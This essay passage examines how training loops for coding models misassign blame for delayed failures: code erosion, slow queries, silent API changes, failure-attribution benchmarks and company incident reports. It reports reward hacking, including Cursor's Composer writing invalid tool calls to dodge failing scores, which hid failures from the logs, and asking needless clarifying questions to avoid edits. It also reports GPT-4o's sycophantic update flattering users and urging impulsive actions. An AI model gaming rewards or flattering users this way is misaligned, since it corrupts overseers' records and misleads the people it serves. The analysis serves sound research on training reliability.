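Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with more than 10 paths, where a function's mass is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, their masses also add up to 200, so erosion is 50%. If a model keeps adding new cases to the big function, erosion rises even if every test passes.

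Erosion averaged 0.68 in the models' attempts and rose over the stages in 77% of them. In 473 human-maintained Python projects, it averaged 0.34 and rose over time in 53%. This comparison is informative but uneven, because each stage of the benchmark adds a feature to a young program, while the human data come from individual commits, many of them to mature programs. Instructions to avoid bad habits lowered GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such instructions did little to slow the decline in quality from stage to stage.

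Erosion is a property of the code, and it counts as debt only if it makes later work harder. Falling scores in long tasks don't prove that it does. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they had to develop one codebase through a series of tasks. The models kept adding features but increasingly broke existing ones. *SWE-CI* (2026) also found that the 20 models it tested struggled to avoid breaking things. But later tasks may be harder in themselves, and bugs the model left behind may also lower its scores, which is a different problem from badly structured code.

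Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. They took sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and had agents carry out each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The task, the agent and the tests were the same in both runs, so any systematic difference had to come from the starting code.

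Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from human code. The gap was 14 points when all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. But in two-thirds of the cases, the agent's code was already failing some of those tests before the later task began. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already done, the agent did about as well as it did from human code (2.7 points better, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better).

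This is the best evidence against the view that AI-written code is generally hard to extend. Most of the difficulty came from old bugs that nobody had fixed, and Pan and colleagues recommend that agents check all earlier behaviour before finishing a change. The result is weaker evidence about technical debt that takes years to appear, because the sequences had only three tasks, the median human change was 17 lines long, and the median project had about 1,700 lines. A layout that slows down a team working on a million-line program might do no harm in a project that small.

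The experiment also shows how training could penalise the wrong change. In one sequence, an agent introduced a bug in how its program split text into lines. It failed the next task because it reused the faulty code, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' version of the code. A training loop that scored each task separately would have penalised the later change, and the earlier change would have kept its good score if the visible tests had missed the bug.

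### Twice the output and no more reverts

Company records can cover longer periods and larger programs than these experiments. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double their number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

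The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem) fell slightly while output doubled. In the week or two after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. An optimistic reader can conclude that the company got twice as much code of about the same quality. He et al. also cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code written with AI help no harder to extend than other code.

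On a pessimistic reading, reverts record only the failures that somebody notices and can easily undo. If a change crashes the payment page, engineers might revert it within the hour, but they are unlikely to revert a year-old module boundary because too much other code depends on it. The people who might have noticed problems were also looking less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review grew to cover 84% of pull requests.

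Rapid growth can also make a constant failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose that engineers always revert 2% of changes three months after accepting them. If they accepted 1,000 changes three months ago and 2,000 this month, this month's 20 reverts equal only 1% of the changes accepted this month. The effect is small for faults that surface within days and large for those that take a year.

Neither reading has decisive support. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but state that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. The increase in output was also concentrated in code repositories created since 2022, where architectural debt has had less time to cause trouble. AI-written pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this means that engineers seldom used AI to undo changes, not that they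 undid fewer of the AI's changes.

Some evidence suggests that code gets worse in other places. According to a summary by Sawada and colleagues, earlier research by He and others found that AI coding tools brought a lasting 30% rise in warnings from code-checking programs and a 41% rise in complexity. The decline in human review may be less general than it looks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations that develop AI, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of heavy AI users accounted for it.

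### A query that slows down as the table grows

In an invented example of a scale-dependent failure, a database reads every row of a table to find a few records. It takes a millionth of a second per row and can run 10 queries at once, and the table gains 20,000 rows a day.

| Day | Rows in the table | Time per query | Queries the database can finish each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.02 seconds | 500 |
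| 25 | 500,000 | 0.5 seconds | 20 |
| 100 | 2 million | 2 seconds | 5 |
| 250 | 5 million | 5 seconds | 2 |

If the page gives up after five seconds, it will fail after day 250 even for a single customer. But if customers send 20 queries a second, the database can't keep up after day 25, and requests start to queue. The same code can therefore last ten times longer in a quiet shop than in a busy one. With an index, the database could find a record among 10 million rows in about 24 steps, compared with about 10 steps among 1,000 rows.

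A loop that collected reactions for a day would record the query as fast and correct. It would give a version with an index the same score, or a slightly lower score if the index took longer to write. Collecting reactions for a month would reveal the failure in the busy shop but not in the quiet one.

Engineers can find this fault without waiting for a complaint by timing the query on tables of different sizes. On 1,000 rows it takes a thousandth of a second, which looks fine. It takes ten times as long on 10,000 rows and a hundred times as long on 100,000. If the pattern holds, the query will take ten seconds on 10 million rows, a size no test has come near. Some code slows down even faster. Checking every pair of customers takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 customers and about 5 billion for 100,000.

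The number of machines can have a similar effect. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa et al., 2017) describes faults that appear only in large installations of distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. In one case, removing a machine from a cluster of hundreds made the others recalculate which of them held which data. The calculation took so long that they fell behind on routine status messages and declared healthy machines dead. A test with a few machines would have shown nothing unusual. Companies can rarely afford to test on hundreds of computers, so the paper proposes simulating a large cluster on a single one.

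A distributed system can also violate a guarantee without slowing down or raising an alarm, for example by keeping one copy of a file when it should keep three. In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) studied 109 such failures in nine widely used systems. Most violated guarantees that dated from the system's first stable release, so years of use and testing hadn't prevented them. The software predates today's coding agents. Somebody also eventually found and reported all of these failures, so they can't show how many remain hidden.

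There is little evidence on whether AI-written code scales worse than human code. In *EffiBench* (2024), a benchmark of 1,000 programming problems, GPT-4's solutions took about three times as long to run, on average, as the human reference solutions. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, and being three times slower at every size is a different problem from slowing down as data grows. In the repositories that Sawada and colleagues examined, performance improvements made up 31 of the 1,543 changes to agents' files and 38 of the 1,695 changes to human files. These similar shares give no sign that the agents' files needed more performance work, but many of them may never have faced heavy use in their first six months.

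Large codebases can also cause errors. In tests up to November 2025, researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools. They found that the tools made more mistakes as the number of files grew, sometimes editing the wrong part of the program. They gave examples but did not report how often the mistakes occurred.

### When an outside library or service changes

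Whether anyone notices an API change depends mainly on what kind of change it is.

| Change by the provider | Effect on a program written for the old version | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| A library removes a function | The program stops when it calls the function | Yes |
| A service renames a field | The program stops, or uses a default value if it has one | Sometimes |
| A library changes a default setting | The program runs but gives different results | Usually not |
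| A service starts splitting long replies into pages | The program processes only the first page | No |
| A service gives a field a new meaning | The program stores the wrong number | No |

A change to a software library can stop a program with an error or alter its results without one. In 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, removed a function for appending rows, and programs that called it stopped with an error. In 2019, scikit-learn, a machine learning library, changed the default number of decision trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. Programs that relied on the default kept running, but their models took longer to train and produced different predictions. Earlier versions had printed a warning about the change, which users could overlook.

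A program can also hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. Programmers often write code that catches any error from a call to an outside service and carries on. If the service later changes its interface, the call fails, but the program keeps running and perhaps shows an old value instead. Overly broad error handling was the most common warning in the study by Liu and colleagues, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of the total. Some of this code is harmless, and the count doesn't show how often it hid a real failure.

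Columbia DAPLab saw this happen in a journal app that was supposed to summarise each entry. The coding agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so every call to the summarising service failed. The app showed the default text "Today was a good day…", so the user had no obvious reason to suspect a fault. The service hadn't changed in this case, but the same code would also have hidden a change.

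Faults of this kind can be present for a long time before the right conditions trigger them. Liu and colleagues describe a call to an outside service that an AI agent added in December 2024 without a time limit. If the service fails to respond, the program may wait forever. The call was still there in the latest version they examined, more than a year later. As long as the service responds promptly, users see no problem, and a feedback loop would count the code as a success.

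Researchers have measured how often library updates break other programs, mainly in Java. *Historical and Impact Analysis of API Breaking Changes* (Xavier et al., 2017) found that about 15% of the interface changes in 317 libraries were incompatible with earlier versions, but these affected only about 2.5% of the programs using the libraries. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa et al., 2022) put the share of affected programs at 7.9%. Most breaking changes are to functions that few other programs use.

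These studies detect changes that make a program fail to compile or link, such as a missing function. They leave out changes of meaning, which raise no error, so the rates may undercount the failures that matter most here. Web services are even harder to study because the provider can change the service for everyone at once, and most of the programs that depend on it are private.

Models can also write code for outdated interfaces, because their training data contain a lot of code written for old versions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests this with 328 Python problems that each require a particular version of a library. The leading commercial models of the time solved about half. Their failures include ordinary mistakes as well as wrong versions, and an agent that can look up documentation or run its code should do better. A program that calls a removed function fails at once, and the model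 can learn from the error, but a program that calls a function whose behavior has changed may pass a simple test and get a good score.

Engineers can find quiet changes without waiting for a complaint by rerunning a program's tests against each new version of a library, or by comparing a service's replies with saved examples. Saved examples reveal a missing field but may not reveal that a field's meaning has changed, because the replies look the same. In the invented payment case, suppose the shop sells goods worth $500,000 a month and the payment service charges 3%. After the change, the program records $485,000. If monthly sales normally vary by 10%, nobody will spot the missing $15,000 on a chart. Comparing each payment with the price of the order would reveal it on the first day. A training loop would have rewarded the program months earlier, whether or not the model had written that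 check into it.

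## Tracing a failure to its cause

Training scores particular outputs, so someone who notices a failure still has to trace it to an output before it can be used for training. If the model worked as an agent and took hundreds of actions, someone may also have to decide which action caused the failure.

People can blame the wrong component, such as the database when the model wrote a query that was too slow, or the model when a search tool returned an outdated document. They can also blame the right model for the wrong step, often the one where the failure became visible. Or they can miss the cause entirely, because it occurred so long ago that they don't connect it with the failure or no longer have a record of it.

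There is little data on how often people blame the wrong component. Pandruju (2026), who builds AI systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in *AI Doesn't Break Where You Think* that teams blame the model for failures that mostly come from bad context, retrieval or tool calls. The article gives no figures. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), researchers collected 100 failed runs by tool-using agents and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A loop that gave every failed run a bad score would have penalised the agent in those 12 too.

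### One loss with two causes

Suppose a model writes a program that calculates an online marketplace's 10% commission. An outside payment service reports each payment in cents, in a field called "amount". A $40 payment arrives as 4000, and the program divides by 100. A year later the service switches to whole dollars and reports a $40 payment as 40. The program reads this as 40 cents, so the marketplace collects 4 cents of commission instead of $4. After 5,000 such payments, the marketplace has lost $19,800.

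Neither the assumption nor the change would have caused the loss alone. If the provider had kept using cents, the calculation would still be right. If the program had compared each amount with the order price, it would have stopped at the first wrong payment. An engineer also approved the code without asking for this check.

Suppose the code earned a score of +1 when the engineer approved it, and the model's developer can now revise that score.

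| Who gets the blame | Score for the code | What training teaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Stays at +1 | Assuming a fixed unit is fine |
| The model | Falls to −1 | Something in this program was bad |
| The engineer | Stays at +1 | Assuming a fixed unit is fine, until reviewers start to reject such code |

Blaming the provider may be right if the marketplace wants compensation. But training should focus on what the model could do differently next time, and blaming the provider leaves the model with the habit that made the change expensive.

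Blaming the model penalizes the whole program, including the correct commission formula. The model will learn to add a check only if training also includes programs that had one and scored better. Blaming the engineer can help indirectly if the company then tells its reviewers to insist on checks. Reviewers will reject later programs without them, and the model will learn from those rejections.

*TRACE* (2026) contains a similar case among its planted faults. An agent follows an instruction file with an outdated limit of $50,000, when the correct limit is $25,000, and sends a $45,000 invoice to the ordinary accounts department instead of to procurement. The agent also ignores two fields, one marking the invoice as needing review and the other showing its approval as pending. The designers recorded the file as the source of the fault and the ignored fields as mere consequences. A developer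 could just as reasonably train the agent to heed those fields.

### Whether to penalise a model for a change it could not foresee

The case against a penalty is that the code was correct when the model wrote it. Two identical programs would get different scores because one provider changed a field and the other didn't, so the score partly measures luck. Penalties could also teach excessive caution. A model that checks everything writes longer code, which people have to read and maintain. It might also learn to write code that catches every error and continues running, which would hide later failures.

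The case for a penalty is that it was predictable that outside services sometimes change, even if this particular change wasn't. A model can learn to add a check that compares the payment with the price of the order, which protects against many kinds of change, including some that nobody has thought of. Luck also averages out over enough programs, so those with a check lose less on average.

Whether a penalty teaches the check depends on its size. Let p be the chance that a field changes harmfully, t the chance that someone traces the loss to the code, L the fall in score when they do, and c the cost of the check in lost reward, for instance because the code takes longer to write. If untraced losses leave the score unchanged, training favours the check when

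p × t × L > c

Suppose one field in 200 changes harmfully and the check lowers the reward by 0.02. If someone traces every loss, the fall in reward, L, must exceed 4 for training to favour the check. A fall from +1 to −1 is only 2, so training would favour leaving the check out. A fall of 20, set to reflect the size of the loss, would be enough. But if someone traces only one loss in ten, L must exceed 40, so even a fall of 20 is too small. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm times its size. The test here also multiplies by t, the share of losses that are traced, so models can learn too little caution when tracing is poor.

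A sensible compromise is to penalise the model for omitting a check rather than for the loss. A developer can change the unit in a test copy of the payment service and see whether the program detects the change. This test scores the code on the day the model writes it and doesn't penalise the model for changes that no reasonable check would catch. Someone still has to decide which checks are worth having, and the best guide is a record of real losses and their causes.

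### Finding the responsible agent and step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of whether language models can trace a failure to its cause. The dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on a question, for example by searching the web. In 126 of the runs, software assembled the team automatically, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

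Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They judged whether a correction would have worked by reasoning about it, without rerunning the system. The labelling took 84 hours. The experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion.

In the marketplace example, this definition would select the assumption about cents, because it came before the provider's change, but only if somebody has already decided the assumption was a mistake, which is the point in dispute.

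Zhang's team had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best at identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was best at finding the exact step, with 14.2%. Choosing a step at random would have scored 11.6% on the same average. All three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made the most decisive errors. That could help a developer choose which component to repair, but training on particular actions requires identifying the error correctly in each case.

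Later work has raised the scores considerably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o but had it trace how an error spreads from step to step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

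| Method | Agent, short runs | Exact step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the correct answer | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, tracing the spread of errors (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Best score by any newer model (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

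The percentages in the last row match counts out of 63 short and 28 long runs, so a lead of three or four points on the long runs amounts to one run.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps in a run used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards before choosing the agent and step that caused the failure. It identified the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The same underlying model found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs when it read each run's whole record at once.

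Zheng's team argues that models contain more of the relevant information than appears in their answers. A simple classifier that read the internal activations of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights picked the right step in 36.5% of short runs, compared with 23.8% for the best way of asking the model. But the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same dataset, so it may have partly learned what errors in that dataset tend to look like.

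### Longer runs and disagreement between people

Tracing is harder when more work follows the mistake. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 natural failures from coding, travel planning and other tasks, averaging 156 steps each. In the median run, 48 steps followed the root cause. In one example, an agent mistook a nightly lodging price for the price of two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget but not the lodging total.

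When all methods used the same model, the best one found the exact step in 24.1% of these runs, compared with 13.2% for the strongest earlier method. The best method named the responsible role in 51.1% of runs. Always naming the role most often to blame in that kind of task would have been right in 40.3%, so guessing could explain much of this result.

People struggle with the same task. When two annotators labelled the same run independently, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements before settling on the final labels.

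*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is wrong to demand a single cause for each failure. Three experts marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The researchers also asked models to rank the steps, and the rankings matched the experts' votes much better than chance. The paper therefore attributes earlier poor results to single-cause labels rather than to the models.

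The labels probably explain part of the problem, but models can still improve a lot on the new test. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.13. When a failure has several plausible causes, a training system also has to decide how much to penalize each one. It could divide the penalty according to the experts' votes, so that a step blamed by only one expert wouldn't receive all of it.

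### Judges that learn shortcuts

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' opinions by planting the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro built 12,326 failed runs. They introduced an error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it then failed, so they knew the cause. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step 80.3% of the time.

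*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that planted errors can be easy to find for the wrong reason. For one agent, which plays a text game about moving objects around a house, the recorded reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right in 99.7% of runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9 points.

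The same weakness appears with natural failures. On a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier that looked at one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

For training, the pattern of a judge's mistakes matters as well as their number. If the judge picks the wrong step at random, the misplaced penalties are spread thinly over many kinds of sound action, and bad actions still receive a disproportionate share. But in Xu and Gao's experiment, the trained models' new mistakes all fell on steps after the error, mostly towards the end. A training loop that relied on such a judge would discourage actions that agents take late in a task, such as running the final check that exposes the error.

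### Root causes in cloud services

Engineers who run cloud services face a similar problem, which they call root-cause analysis. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fault can spread through several services, so the symptoms may appear far from the cause. OpenRCA, a benchmark with 335 real failures, tests whether a model can find the cause from the affected systems' logs and measurements. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best early result was about 11%, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models still solve well under half.

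Scores are higher on *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a set of 754 reproducible faults, where the best were 78% and 68% on two test applications. But in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it. A training system that checked only the final diagnosis would reward these answers as much as well-supported ones.

Engineers agree well when the categories are broad. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a shared rulebook to sort incidents into four categories, such as infrastructure failures, and repeated labels matched about 90% of the time. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), two site reliability engineers agreed on 85% of 27 judgements about why a model's diagnosis had failed. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Neither figure shows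 that engineers would agree on which line of code or which decision was at fault.

High agreement can also come from leaving causes out. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports near-perfect agreement on root causes, but when there were disputes over incidents that fitted several categories, only the most prominent category was recorded. Under that rule, the marketplace's loss would probably count as a provider change, and the missing check would not be counted. Incidents with more than one cause are common. In 45.8% of the 120 incidents in *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a collection of bugs in distributed systems, annotators had to name more than one faulty block of code. Incidents at Anthropic and Amazon have also had mixed or disputed causes.

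### One score for a thousand steps

Even when people correctly trace a failure to a particular run, training still has to divide the blame among the run's steps, a problem called credit assignment. In the simplest policy-gradient training, the whole run gets one score, and the difference between that score and a baseline scales the update for every step.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to build the commission program and the run scores −1 against a baseline of 0.5. Every step gets the same multiplier, −1.5, including the 999 that were sound. Sound steps also appear in runs that succeed, so the unfair penalties tend to cancel out, but only over a large number of runs.

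A simplified task with T steps gives an idea. Suppose the agent does each step well or badly with equal probability, and the final score is the number of good steps minus the number of bad ones. Doing one particular step well instead of badly raises the score by 2. The other T − 1 steps move the score up and down at random, with a standard deviation of √(T − 1). If a developer compares the runs that got this step right with those that got it wrong, then after N runs the estimated effect is

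2 ± 2√((T − 1) / N)

where the second term is the standard error. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 4(T − 1) runs. That is 36 runs for a 10-step task and about 4,000 for a 1,000-step task, although every score is correct.

A real model can apply what it learns about one step to similar steps, so it doesn't need thousands of runs for each decision. But two long runs rarely contain the same decision in the same situation, and many tasks give only a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes credit assignment as a central bottleneck that gets worse as runs become more complex.

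A run can also succeed despite poor steps. *DataTrace* cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, reached a correct solution through chaotic or unverified steps. A single good score for the whole run rewards those steps along with the rest.

Developers can give each step its own credit, but those estimates are noisy too. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes mixing credit for the whole run with credit for single steps, in proportions that vary by step. This method had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on simulated household and shopping tasks, with models of up to 7 billion weights. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead revises the estimated value of each step after the outcome is known.

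Imperfect tracing can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's own lessons. Their method changed the agent's instructions rather than its weights, and it relied on complete records of recent runs. The Who&When runs and the long runs in LongRCA Bench also come with records that contain the cause. A team struggling with a module boundary that was misplaced a year earlier may have no such record, and a better judge wouldn't help without one.

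## What companies have reported about their own feedback loops

Companies sometimes publish accounts of faults in the systems that train and run their models, with details that outsiders could hardly get otherwise. These accounts are themselves a biased sample, because each describes a fault that somebody noticed and that the company chose to publish or journalists uncovered. They can show that a mechanism exists in real products, but not how often it operates. They also over-represent faults that surface within days or months, and none of the cases below involves a design decision that caused trouble a year later.

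### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on customers' reactions. Cursor calls the technique real-time RL and first used it for Tab, its code-completion feature. Coding models like Composer learn mainly in simulated environments. These imitate the computer fairly well but are much worse at imitating the person giving instructions, so Cursor wanted to train on the reactions of real users.

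In each cycle, software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these sessions, turns them into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if no scores drop significantly. Because the cycle takes only about five hours, nearly all the data come from the same version that Cursor is training. Data from older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

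Cursor tested the results by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the improved version, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates or margins of error. The first two measures are also user reactions, the same kind of data the rewards come from, so they aren't an independent check on the code.

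### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor's model Composer has to write a valid tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training system originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Discarding an example had the same effect as giving it an average score, which was better than the score for failing. Composer therefore learned to write invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

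Discarding broken calls also distorts the records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fails 80 of 100 hard tasks. If it learns to write a broken call on 70 of those 80, the records contain 20 successes and 10 failures. The recorded success rate rises from 20% to 67%, although the model completes no more tasks than before. Failures went missing from the logs of ordinary conversations because users stayed silent, whereas at Cursor they went missing because of the model's own behaviour, which training reinforced. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

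The other fault was in the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. The model couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so someone reading a single conversation might have found the question sensible. But the reward never penalised asking too often, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor caught the problem because it was monitoring this share, and it changed the reward to stabilise it. The simulated booking assistant of Williams and colleagues had learned a similar evasion, talking users out of booking.

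### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that a model has more opportunities to exploit flaws in a live product than in a simulation, because every stage from data collection to reward can have one, but they argue that cheating is also more likely to be detected. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and there may be nothing to show that the score is wrong. Real customers have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat effectively helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

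This is plausible when customers can see the fault. It also depends on the reward capturing what customers really want, as Jackson and colleagues state. Their example of the clarifying questions gives the argument little support, because the company found the problem through monitoring while the reward was encouraging it.

Users currently react within about an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. That is enough time to notice a crash or a misunderstood request, but not the hypothetical slow query, which took at least 25 days to cause trouble, or a payment field whose meaning changes months later. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less often. It predicts that feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But they will still judge it when the agent hands it over, before anyone has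 tried to extend the code, and each judgment will cover many more steps.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. This could help with some scale-dependent failures, because a slow query would show up early at a company that already has very large tables.

### Ratings and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that even a large amount of feedback can misdirect training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

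OpenAI normally tests many small changes separately before combining them in one model. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, one of which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

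Some invented numbers show how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the scores are

candid answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer ranks above the candid one when w is more than one-third. If w starts at zero and three changes each add 0.15, any one or two of them leave the candid answer ahead. All three together raise w to 0.45 and put the flattering answer ahead, which testing the changes one at a time would not reveal.

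The combined model also went through several checks before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI had none |

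OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings. If people give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on ratings will become more flattering and then do well in a trial that uses the same kind of rating.

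By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The fault was relatively easy to find because anyone reading the answers could notice their tone. OpenAI also had feedback from users, whose ratings it had used in training as evidence of quality.

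OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the measurements looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and try some updates first with volunteers. In its earlier post, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of or later regret, but a user can stay satisfied for years with an answer they never discover is wrong.

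### Several faults behind similar complaints

Users may complain about bad answers that have nothing to do with the model's weights. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

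| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| A misconfiguration corrupted the choice of words | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A change exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

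The first fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over the servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once this had happened to a user, their later requests were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing, so users' reports contradicted each other.

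An example with invented complaint rates shows why the early reports were hard to interpret. Suppose users complain about 1% of ordinary answers and 5% of answers from the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.03%, which is easy to mistake for chance. If 16% do, it rises to 1.64%, and almost half of the complaints are about answers from the wrong servers. A training loop that penalised the model for every complaint would then often penalise it for problems the wrong servers caused. The postmortem doesn't mention any training on these complaints, so it is evidence only of how such an error could arise.

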